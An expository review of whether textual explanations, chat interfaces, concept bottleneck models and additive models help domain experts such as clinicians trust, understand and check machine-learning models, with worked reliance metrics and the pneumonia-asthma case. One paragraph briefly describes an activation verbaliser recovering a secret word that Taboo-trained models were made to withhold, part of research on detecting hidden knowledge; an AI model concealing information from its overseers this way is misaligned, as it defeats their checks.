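# Do explanations in words help domain experts trust, understand and check interpretable models?

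## Textual access and how its effects are measured

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people how a model reaches its outputs. Many of those people are domain experts, such as doctors, loan officers or fraud analysts, who may not know any machine learning. In a typical case, a clinician opens a chest X-ray and an AI system displays one finding, pneumonia, with a sentence that gives a reason, such as a patchy opacity at the base of the right lung. She has to accept or reject the finding. The sentence will read like a line from a colleague's report whether it points her to something she had overlooked, describes an opacity that is not there, or describes a real opacity that has another cause.

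*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students with a system that was right 70% of the time. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. Across all the tested forms of explanation, half of the participants also trusted false AI diagnoses. Doctors can evidently want an explanation and still be misled while reading one, so a study of whether explanations help has to measure something other than demand for them.

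### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

A model is interpretable by design when it computes its predictions through parts that a person can read. An explainable boosting machine adds up one readable curve per input, and a concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts, then computes its answer from them. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model has made its prediction. Such an explanation can be plausible (convincing to the reader) without being faithful (reflecting what the model computed).

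Written explanations don't fit neatly on either side of this division. Kayser and colleagues class their text-writing system as self-explaining because one network produces both the finding and the sentence explaining it. But the network picks the finding first and then writes a sentence to go with it, so a clinician could delete half the sentence without changing the prediction. For someone who wants to inspect how the model reached its answer, the sentence is much closer to a post-hoc account than to a readable model.

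### Four forms of textual access

Textual access covers any means of inspecting a model through words. The simplest form is a list of **named concepts**. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a model that estimates ten clinical measures from a knee X-ray, including "joint space narrowing" and "bone spurs", and uses them to grade arthritis. Each name is only a label, but it refers to a number that the model uses to compute the grade. If a radiologist reads the value for bone spurs and decides that the supposed spur is an artifact of the image, they can change the value, and the model recomputes the grade. This change is called an intervention.

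The clinician in the opening case was given a **written reason for one prediction**, or natural-language explanation. Systems that produce these explanations imitate sentences radiologists write, such as "Bibasilar opacities may represent atelectasis or pneumonia." This sentence describes what is visible (hazy areas at the base of both lungs), offers two diagnoses for it (collapsed lung tissue or infection), and hedges with "may". Kayser and colleagues trained their system on sentences from real radiology reports, so it learned radiologists' hedges too. How confident its output sounds therefore depends partly on how radiologists write.

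With **question and answer about a model**, the expert chooses what to ask. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a chat system for this and tried it on a disease-prediction model; 73% of the healthcare workers in their evaluation agreed that they would use it over existing systems. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built a similar system for a loan-approval model. Users could ask which features mattered most for an applicant, or what minimum change to the applicant's profile would flip the prediction. Each question triggers one of five standard explanation methods, and the chat returns the result as a chart, a short text or both. In one version, GPT-4 turned the results into fluent prose. The conversation makes these methods easier to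 use but does not add a new source of information about the model.

The newest form is **descriptions of internal activations**, the numbers a neural network holds partway through its computation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained an activation verbaliser, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. One test used models trained to play Taboo by hinting at a secret word without stating it. Given the activations and a direct question, the verbaliser named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that also used the model's internals. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) applies the method to image generators, and illustrates the basic task with a question about a model's conversational style and the answer "A pirate-like style".

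Medical versions are simpler so far. Software splits the activations into thousands of separate features, and a language model writes a label for each. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, labelled the features of MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. One label reads "Aortic tortuosity or calcification identified in chest imaging." They scored each label by how well a language model could use it to predict when the feature would be active. Only 288 of 16,384 features scored above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 7,500 scored below 0.5, the level of guessing. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, got better results with CT and MRI images, though they looked only at the 100 most coherent features of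 each of two models. A second AI model, shown the images and five candidate descriptions, ranked the right one first for 83 features of one model and 70 of the other. Both studies used software to judge the descriptions, and Wesp and colleagues name evaluation by experts as a key next step.

The main alternatives to textual explanations are saliency maps and feature-importance scores. A saliency map is an overlay on an image that marks the regions with the most influence on the prediction. For tables and text, feature-importance scores give each input a number for how strongly it influenced the prediction and in which direction. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used such scores to highlight words in hotel reviews that an AI system had classified as genuine or fake. These displays show where the influence is but don't explain what it means. A bright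 patch over the lower right lung could mean the model responded to an opacity, a tube or the edge of a rib, and the clinician has to work out which.

### Trust, reliance, understanding and error detection

Following the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See, *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) defines trust roughly as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Researchers measure this attitude by questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale, and the six-item survey in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) includes "I can depend on the AI". Even the most common trust questionnaire has problems. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski (2024) tested it on 1,485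 people and found that the answers fell into two factors, trust and distrust, although it was designed to measure only one.

Reliance is behaviour, specifically whether a person follows the AI's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the two simplest measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of one half. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

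People can rely on advice without trusting its source, as when a customer doubts a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available. They can also trust a system in general but overrule it in a particular case. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment with 200 online participants, highlighting words made people more willing to take up correct advice but barely changed their average trust rating (4.45 without highlights, 4.40 with them). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares participants' reported reliance with their behaviour. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. The two measures are related, but far too loosely for a trust score to replace observed behaviour.

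Understanding is harder to measure. Asking people whether they understand a model yields only their opinion. A stricter test is to have them predict the model's output on new cases. Kayser and colleagues call this arguably the closest proxy for full transparency, but doubt that it suits radiology, where predictions are nuanced and explanations complicated. Researchers can also ask questions about the model that have a right answer. In a study by He and colleagues, users named the three features that most influenced their own decision, and the researchers scored each list against the ranking from SHAP, a common feature-importance method. SHAP's top feature earned 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1. Features lower on the user's list counted for less, and scores were scaled so that a perfect list scored 1. This measure is also limited because SHAP is itself a post-hoc method, so a high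 score shows only that the user weighs the features as SHAP ranks them.

Error detection can mean two different things. One is catching a single wrong output, as when a clinician rejects "pneumonia" on an X-ray that shows none. Researchers test this by mixing right and wrong outputs and counting how many wrong ones people reject. The other is finding a systematic fault, a defect that makes the model repeatedly produce wrong outputs. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a skin-cancer system that shows an expert the logical rule behind each prediction. If the rule depends on rulers, dense hair or the dark corners of a photograph, the expert can rewrite it without them.

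An expert who catches a model's individual errors may still miss its systematic faults, and vice versa. A dermatologist could reject ten false alarms without noticing that every picture contained a ruler. A colleague who knew about the rulers would still have to examine the next mole, because some moles next to rulers are cancers. To test whether systematic faults can be found, researchers need a model with a known defect, which they usually have to plant. For example, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on risky financial advice and checked whether their verbaliser could name what had changed, but no domain experts took part.

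### Two rates that accuracy conceals

Agreement and switching are easy to count, but neither shows whether the advice deserved to win. Final accuracy has a different gap. If a clinician ends up right, she may have judged the advice well, or she and the AI may simply have had the same idea. Schemmer and colleagues therefore record an answer before the AI's advice appears and another one after it, and set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice coincide. Two rates come out of what remains. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right:

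$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{all cases with the person first wrong and the AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person kept their own right answer}}{\text{all cases with the person first right and the AI wrong}}$$

In an invented example, a reader judges whether each of 20 X-rays shows pneumonia and gets 12 right before seeing any advice.

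| Reader's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | What the reader does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | Keeps the answer | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Keeps 1, switches on 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | Switches on 4, keeps 2 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

RAIR is 4/6, or 67%, and RSR is 1/4, or 25%. The reader ends with 13 right answers, compared with 12 on her own and 14 for the AI. She switched to the AI's answer in 7 of the 10 disagreements, and 17 of her 20 final answers match the AI's. This heavy reliance gained her only one right answer, because switching corrected four wrong answers but replaced three right ones. In general, the change in right answers is RAIR times the number of cases where only the AI was right, minus (1 − RSR) times the number where only the person was right. When the two groups of cases are of similar size, someone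 who switches indiscriminately ends up with about the same accuracy whether they switch rarely or constantly.

This reader would have got 14 cases right by following the AI every time. She would have got 18 by picking the right side in all 10 disagreements, missing only the two cases that she and the AI both got wrong. Nobody should expect her to reach 18, because some AI errors are random and have no pattern for a person to detect, as Schemmer and colleagues point out. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more realistic ceiling, the best result obtainable by combining the information in the person's predictions with that in the AI's.

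Real data can closely resemble the invented case. He and colleagues gave 306 participants ten loan applications each, with AI advice that was right on 70% of them. People who saw only the advice agreed with it in 74% of their final decisions and got 62% right. People who could also question a GPT-4 chat assistant agreed in 89% and got 63% right. RAIR was 48% with the assistant and 35% without it, while RSR was 11% with it and 57% without it. Individual RSR scores are crude because each participant received only three wrong pieces of advice, so a single decision can move a score by a third or more, but the drop in the average is far too large for this to explain.

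A score that combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice can mislead in the same way. It rises when people follow the AI more often in general, as long as the AI is right more often than not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised this score, called appropriate reliance, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that the explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

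RAIR and RSR require an initial answer given without AI advice, but many clinical tools display their finding together with the image. Kayser and colleagues followed this clinical practice, so they instead compare accuracy when the advice was right with accuracy when it was wrong. Some studies of doctors do collect an initial answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses after AI advice, depending on the physician, and occasionally replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong suggestion. Such studies are rare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them had recruited lay people or crowd workers.

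## The case for letting experts question a model in words

A doctor who doubts a colleague's diagnosis can ask for the reasons and then question them. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* that she should be able to question a prediction model in the same way, treating it as "another colleague".

The argument starts with experts who know their field but not how to use explanation software. A cardiologist knows how blood pressure should affect the risk of a heart attack, so she is more likely than most programmers to notice if a model has the effect backwards. But to see the effect, she has to choose an explanation method, run it and read the resulting chart, none of which she was trained to do. Simplifying the chart only partly solves the problem, because people have different questions. A doctor treating a patient wants to know what drove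 that patient's score, while a policy researcher who studies loan approvals may want to know how the model treats self-employed applicants as a group. No fixed display can cover every such question, but in a conversation people can ask their own.

In a conversation, the expert can also follow up on an odd answer to find out whether it reflects a fault in the model or a real pattern in the patients. Typing a question takes seconds and requires no code, so she will probably inspect the model more often than she would with harder tools. Lakkaraju and colleagues expect trust to be better founded as a result, since it should grow or shrink depending on whether repeated questioning shows that the model is right for the right reasons.

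There is good evidence that people misread charts and some evidence that they want to question models in conversation, but very little that making a model easier to question leads anyone to inspect it more closely.

### Misread charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use two popular explanation tools to find ordinary faults in a dataset and a model. They asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong in their daily work, then built these problems into an exercise with 1994 US census data, where a model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven practitioners each received the data, a model and one of the tools. Six had an additive model, the family that includes the explainable boosting machine, with a plot of its curve for each input. The other five had SHAP charts for a model they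 could not read directly.

The researchers planted one fault by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, imitating a common shortcut for missing data. This made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. Another looked at the spike and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under different names. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as a catch. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

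A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Depending on the chart, between 2% and 6% could accurately describe what the score axis represented, and about half did not understand it at all. Kaur and colleagues also gave about half of the respondents charts with the labels rearranged so that the least influential inputs appeared the most influential. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as everyone else did. Across all groups, roughly two thirds rated its readiness above neutral.

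This evidence only indirectly supports letting experts question a model in words. The participants were data scientists, and none were given explanations in words. Respondents with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately, so most doctors would presumably read them less accurately, although a doctor might be quicker to notice an odd medical curve. People also read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which suggests that the choice of model matters as well as the medium.

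One participant asked for something like dialogue: "can the tool follow up?" The spike at 38 shows how follow-up questions could help. Someone who suspected it could ask how many people in the data are 38, compared with 37 and 39, and then how many of them earn more than $50,000. If those two answers showed a surplus of high earners at 38, they would point to the filled-in values. But a person has to suspect the spike before asking about it, and the participant who thought it made sense had no reason to ask.

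### What doctors and policy researchers asked for

Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed 26 people for half an hour each. Fourteen were doctors who also do research, and 12 were policy researchers who study financial decisions such as loan approvals. All used methods such as SHAP or LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the cases around it. Eleven said they understood how LIME works. None understood the inner workings of any other method, though they all used feature scores in their work and typically looked at the top five to eight.

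All 26 interviewees valued getting some insight into otherwise opaque models. But 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation about an explanation, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. Twenty-four brought up dialogue before the interviewers did. Many also wanted explanations for groups of cases, because the standard tools mainly explain one prediction at a time.

Twenty-four interviewees wanted a dialogue system so they could stop writing commands, and 17 wanted it to choose the explanation method for them. Twenty-four also wanted it to tell them how accurate its explanations are. One said they constantly worried about using a wrong explanation or ignoring a right one. Chat alone does not remove that worry, because presenting a wrong ranking of features in a sentence instead of a bar chart does not correct it.

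These requests came from people who had already used explanation tools for months, and three of the paper's five authors went on to build a system that meets them. Still, the interviews suggest that engineers are not the only people who want to question a model in conversation. Lakkaraju and colleagues also warned that a language model allowed to write replies freely could produce unpredictable or incorrect answers, and suggested that scripted replies might be necessary where such errors are unacceptable.

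### How TalkToModel answers a question

TalkToModel, the system that followed, uses a language model to interpret questions but not to compose the answers. A doctor exploring a model that predicts diabetes could ask what it predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10.

The system first **parses** the question, or translates it into a formal query. Slack and colleagues defined about two dozen operations for these queries and trained T5, a small language model by current standards, to combine them. Here the query needs a "filter" operation to keep the patients over 30, a "change" operation to add 10 to each BMI, and a "predict" operation to run the model with and without the change. As T5 writes the query, the software blocks any continuation that would break the rules of the query language, so the computer can always execute the result.

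Next, the system **runs the query** on the model and the patient records. The model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the group with BMI unchanged and for 69.9% with the higher BMI. Finally, the system **puts the result into words** by inserting these figures into a prewritten template, so T5 does not generate any of the figures in the answer.

The doctor can then ask how important BMI is for the same group. A "previous filter" operation recovers the restriction to patients over 30, so she need not repeat it. Importance is harder to compute than a prediction because different post-hoc methods give different rankings. TalkToModel runs SHAP and four settings of LIME, then tests each ranking by adding random noise to the features it places highest. The basic measure is

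$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m) \right|$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability for patient $x$, $m$ marks the features to disturb, $\epsilon_n$ is one random draw of noise, and $N$ is 10,000. The software calculates this for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half of the features, and adds up the results. It keeps the ranking with the highest total, on the reasoning that disturbing the features that really matter should move the prediction most. In the published example, BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among eight features, and the reply calls it "highly important".

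She can also ask which patients the model tends to get wrong. The system fits a small decision tree to the model's known errors and returns the patterns it finds. One pattern, based partly on BMI and glucose, covered 53 patients, and the model was wrong about 62.3% of them. This feature comes closest to helping an expert find a systematic fault, though it works only where the records contain the true diagnoses.

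The weak point is the translation of questions into queries. T5 produced exactly the right query for 76.8% of test questions about the diabetes data, 66.4% of those about criminal reoffending and 63.5% of those about credit. Blocking ungrammatical queries does not help with this, because a grammatical query can still be the wrong one, and the user then gets a correct answer to a different question from the one she asked.

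### The test against a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, an open-source tool that offers similar analyses through tabs and menus. They recruited 45 healthcare workers online, including doctors, pharmacists, dentists and medical scribes. Forty-three of them had, at most, read articles about machine learning. The other 13 participants were machine-learning professionals. Everyone received a tutorial on both tools and answered five multiple-choice questions with each, in random order. The answer options included "Could not determine".

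| Group and tool | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Machine-learning professionals, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Machine-learning professionals, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Participants were also faster with chat, taking a median of 76 seconds per question, compared with 159 with the dashboard. Among the healthcare workers, 82% found chat easier and 78% were more confident in the answers they reached with it. The professionals were less keen, and only 54% said they would be more likely to use chat in future. One of them would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

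This is a large effect for a system these people had little training to use. Much of it came from the difficulty of navigating the dashboard. The healthcare workers made 47% of their dashboard mistakes on two questions about the most important features for a single prediction. To answer them, users had to open the right tab, select the right patient and sort the features, whereas in chat they could just ask. This is what we would expect from the human-factors argument. The professionals struggled with the dashboard as much as the healthcare workers did.

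The tasks, however, gave participants the question, typically one like "Is glucose more important than age for the model's prediction on data point 49?" Coming up with such a specific question is most of the work. The study therefore tested whether people could retrieve an answer. It didn't test whether a nurse or pharmacist would have thought of the question, which is the part of the argument that matters most for safety.

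Participants also did not have to recognise a wrong prediction. Each set of questions included one about errors, such as how many patients the model had wrongly classed as diabetic, but the software counts these by comparing predictions with recorded diagnoses. No participant judged the model wrong about a patient whose diagnosis was unknown, and Slack and colleagues planted no fault for them to find. The healthcare workers' trust in TalkToModel still rose during the survey, from "somewhat agree" to "agree". Slack and colleagues warn that easier access could create "a false sense of trust". The loan experiment by He and colleagues, which included wrong advice, gives some support to this warning, since people with a GPT-4 assistant rejected far less of the wrong advice.

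### Newer chat systems

Current language models can translate users' questions into function calls without special training. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general-purpose model a list of functions with descriptions, and the model picks which to run and fills in details such as the patient number. In a test on energy forecasting, the best model chose exactly the expected functions and details for up to 94% of requests. That is well above TalkToModel's 76.8%, although the test questions were different. Users also see which functions the assistant ran, so they have some chance of spotting a misunderstanding.

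In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) tested six language models on 343 requests about a heart-disease model. When a request did not specify a patient, two of the language models sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without mentioning it. The language model they later used with human participants handled 87% of all requests correctly, but only 2 of the 15 that conflicted with something earlier in the conversation.

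Both teams then compared the assistant with the same kind of dashboard that Slack and colleagues had used. Krjutškov and colleagues recruited three energy specialists with 10 to 20 years of experience to manage an office building's energy consumption. Together, the specialists gave 14 correct answers out of 15 with the dashboard and 15 out of 15 with chat. Everyone used the dashboard first, so practice could explain the difference. All three gave the chat assistant the top rating for willingness to use it again.

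Barbu and colleagues varied the order and got a more interesting result, although it comes from only five people. They recruited ten participants with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other bad-faith participation. The remaining five used both chat and a dashboard to examine a decision tree that predicts heart disease. One task was to find the feature that contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient. Four of the five found it with chat. With the dashboard, all five gave the top feature for the model as a whole, which the dashboard displayed next to the answer for the individual patient. Advocates of conversation worry about this misreading.

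Chat also introduced a misunderstanding when one participant, asked to describe the predictive model, named the language model that ran the chat. Anyone who believes that a chatbot is making the diagnosis will look for the wrong kinds of error. Participants typically rated chat two points out of five higher than the dashboard for ease, clarity and their own understanding, but the median ratings for trust and future use were equal. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two tools the same on every measure, and all three people interviewed wanted chat and dashboard combined.

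Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*, had already built such a combination and backed its explanations with scientific evidence. Barbu and colleagues report that in a study with 30 healthcare professionals, the conversation helped participants understand the model's assessments more clearly. The study did not include a dashboard with the same explanation methods but without the chat, so how much the chat itself contributed remains unknown.

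### Language models that read the curves

All these chat systems rely on post-hoc methods to say which features matter. An additive model doesn't need them because its curves are the computation, and a language model can read those curves as text. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, proposed this as a way to give domain experts "textual access" to a model. They converted each curve into a list of intervals and values, and asked GPT-4 to describe the overall pattern before answering specific questions. GPT-4 then combined its summaries of the separate curves into an account of the whole model. Working curve by curve was necessary at the time because a model that predicts death from pneumonia took 43,592 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), more than GPT-4 could read at once. The model's longest curve took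 only 2,345.

GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, compared with 3 for GPT-3.5, and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves, compared with 9. GPT-4 could also compare a curve with medical knowledge, which is more useful to a doctor. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death fell as creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, rose beyond about 5. GPT-4 described this as counterintuitive and suggested that there might be too few such patients to learn from, or that the sickest patients might receive more aggressive care. A clinician rated the response as accurate and potentially useful. The expert did not have to suspect anything first, which partly solves the problem of the spike at 38.

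A language model with medical knowledge could also describe the curve that knowledge suggests instead of the actual one. To test this, Bordt and colleagues took a model of survival on the *Titanic* and swapped its values for men and women. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male raised the chance of survival in the altered curve, and described this as counterintuitive. The researchers called such evidence "far from conclusive", and their only test of the method with a domain expert was the one clinician's rating.

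Language models have since become much better at inspecting models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, including two explainable boosting machines, and made 24 copies, each with one serious flaw. In some copies, a known risk factor appeared to protect patients. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, yet it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and listed it first in 68 of those. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of problem to report, so the study does not show how well it would find a flaw of an unexpected kind.

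An expert who received these reports would still have to sort through them. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The explainable boosting machines drew an average of 22.5 reports per audit because their curves consist of many small steps. The expert also could not safely rely on the first item in each list. In audits of models without a planted flaw, 21 of 24 lists reported at least one problem, and the first item passed the check in only 6 of them.

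GPT-6 Astra also proposed 601 unexpected medical relationships it had found in the unaltered models. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors. Creatinine in the pneumonia model shows how plausible such a finding can sound once a language model gives a reason for it. No clinicians took part in the stroke study, so the study did not test whether they would pick the real flaw out of a list of 20. Liu and Yang suggest having a program test every reported problem on the model before a person reads it.

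## The case for models built from named parts

When a language model describes a prediction model, the expert has to consider that either model could be wrong. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, written before fluent chatbots existed, Rudin (2018) argued that people should make decisions about health or liberty with models they can read directly, because adding an explanation to an opaque model only gives them a second model to troubleshoot.

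### Why an added explanation falls short

If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it would be a readable model that could replace the original. So a separate explanation has to be wrong about the model in some cases. If it is right 90% of the time, a doctor can't tell whether her patient belongs to the other 10%.

Software can narrow this gap by running both models and flagging the cases where their outputs differ, but it can't flag those where they reach the same output from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But the fitted model could not show which inputs COMPAS used, because age and criminal history correlate with race in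 these data. A score that used only age and criminal history could have produced the same pattern.

An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two almost identical saliency maps for one photograph, one marking the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a flute.

She had simplified models and saliency maps in mind, but her argument also applies to written reasons such as those from Kayser and colleagues' X-ray system, which writes its sentence after picking the finding. The argument matters more for finding a systematic fault than for catching a single wrong output, because a doctor can notice that a sentence describes an opacity that isn't there without knowing how the network produced it.

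Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. That trade-off is the usual defence of opaque models. In data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the results and then repairing the data improved it significantly. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

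### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

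The team also tried a program that learned readable rules. One of its rules gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. This is medically backwards, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than patients in general. Hospitals that relied on a model with this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home the people who most needed that care.

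The neural networks had surely learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but decided not to use the networks because nobody could see what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, in which they could simply change the weight on asthma.

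Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted an additive model of the kind that includes the explainable boosting machine:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_j$ is the curve that converts the patient's value for feature $j$ into points. The last sum holds a few pairwise terms, for features such as age and cancer whose effects depend on each other. The model adds up the points and converts the total into a probability. For a patient whose baseline risk is 10%, being over 85 adds about 0.35 points, which raises the risk to about 14% if nothing else changes. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise the risk from 10% to at least 23%.

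Since asthma has its own term, anyone who looked at that term's graph could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk. An expert could delete the term or redraw its curve so that asthma raised the risk. The software centres every curve on zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not push predictions up or down overall. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. The additive model was no less accurate than the alternatives, scoring 0.857 on these data, compared with 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

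This is a good example of what a readable model makes possible, but it's weak evidence of how often experts would benefit. The researchers already knew about asthma when they opened the graph, and nobody counted the faults they missed. When Kaur and colleagues planted a fault in census data, most participants did not notice it. The graph shows only a negative number next to the word "asthma", so recognising the problem also took outside knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma patients.

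Repairing the curve also takes judgement, because the data include too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to estimate the corrected risk. The repaired model would probably score worse on the project's own test patients, because those with asthma had received intensive care too. Caruana (2017) nevertheless argued in a talk that, for safety, a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it.

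### Concepts between the image and the answer

An additive model needs inputs that already mean something, such as age or temperature. The inputs to an X-ray model are pixels, and a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for each pixel. A concept bottleneck model therefore turns the image into named concepts first. In the notation of Koh and colleagues, an encoder $g$ maps the image $x$ to a list of concept values $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a predictor $f$ maps those values to the answer $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. Because the predictor receives only these values, changing a concept can change the answer, which is not true of a network that produces concepts alongside its answer.

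Suppose a model distinguishes two similar North American birds, the yellow-billed cuckoo and the black-billed cuckoo. Its encoder gives each of three field marks a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The predictor multiplies each value by a weight (invented for this example), adds the results to a starting value of −3, and converts the total into a probability that the bird is a yellow-billed cuckoo. In the example photograph, the bill is in shadow.

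| Field mark | Weight | Encoder's value | Points | Points after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow on the bill | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Reddish-brown wing | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Large white tail spots | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Starting value | | | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Total | | | −0.45 | 3.15 |
| Probability of yellow-billed | | | 39% | 96% |

The model's first answer is black-billed. If a birdwatcher can see yellow on the bill, she can change that value from 0.1 to 1, and the model recomputes and changes its answer. She only needs to know the bill's colour, not the species. But if she mistook a reflection for yellow, the model would give a wrong answer with the same 96% confidence. She also has nowhere to enter the colour of the ring around the eye, which birdwatchers use too.

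Koh and colleagues tested such corrections in 2020 using software instead of people. For each correction, the software inserted the concept's recorded true value. On knee X-rays, which the model graded for arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the recorded values came from one radiologist's reading of the image, so the researchers thought a radiologist and the model together might do better than either alone. They said that showing this would take careful human studies.

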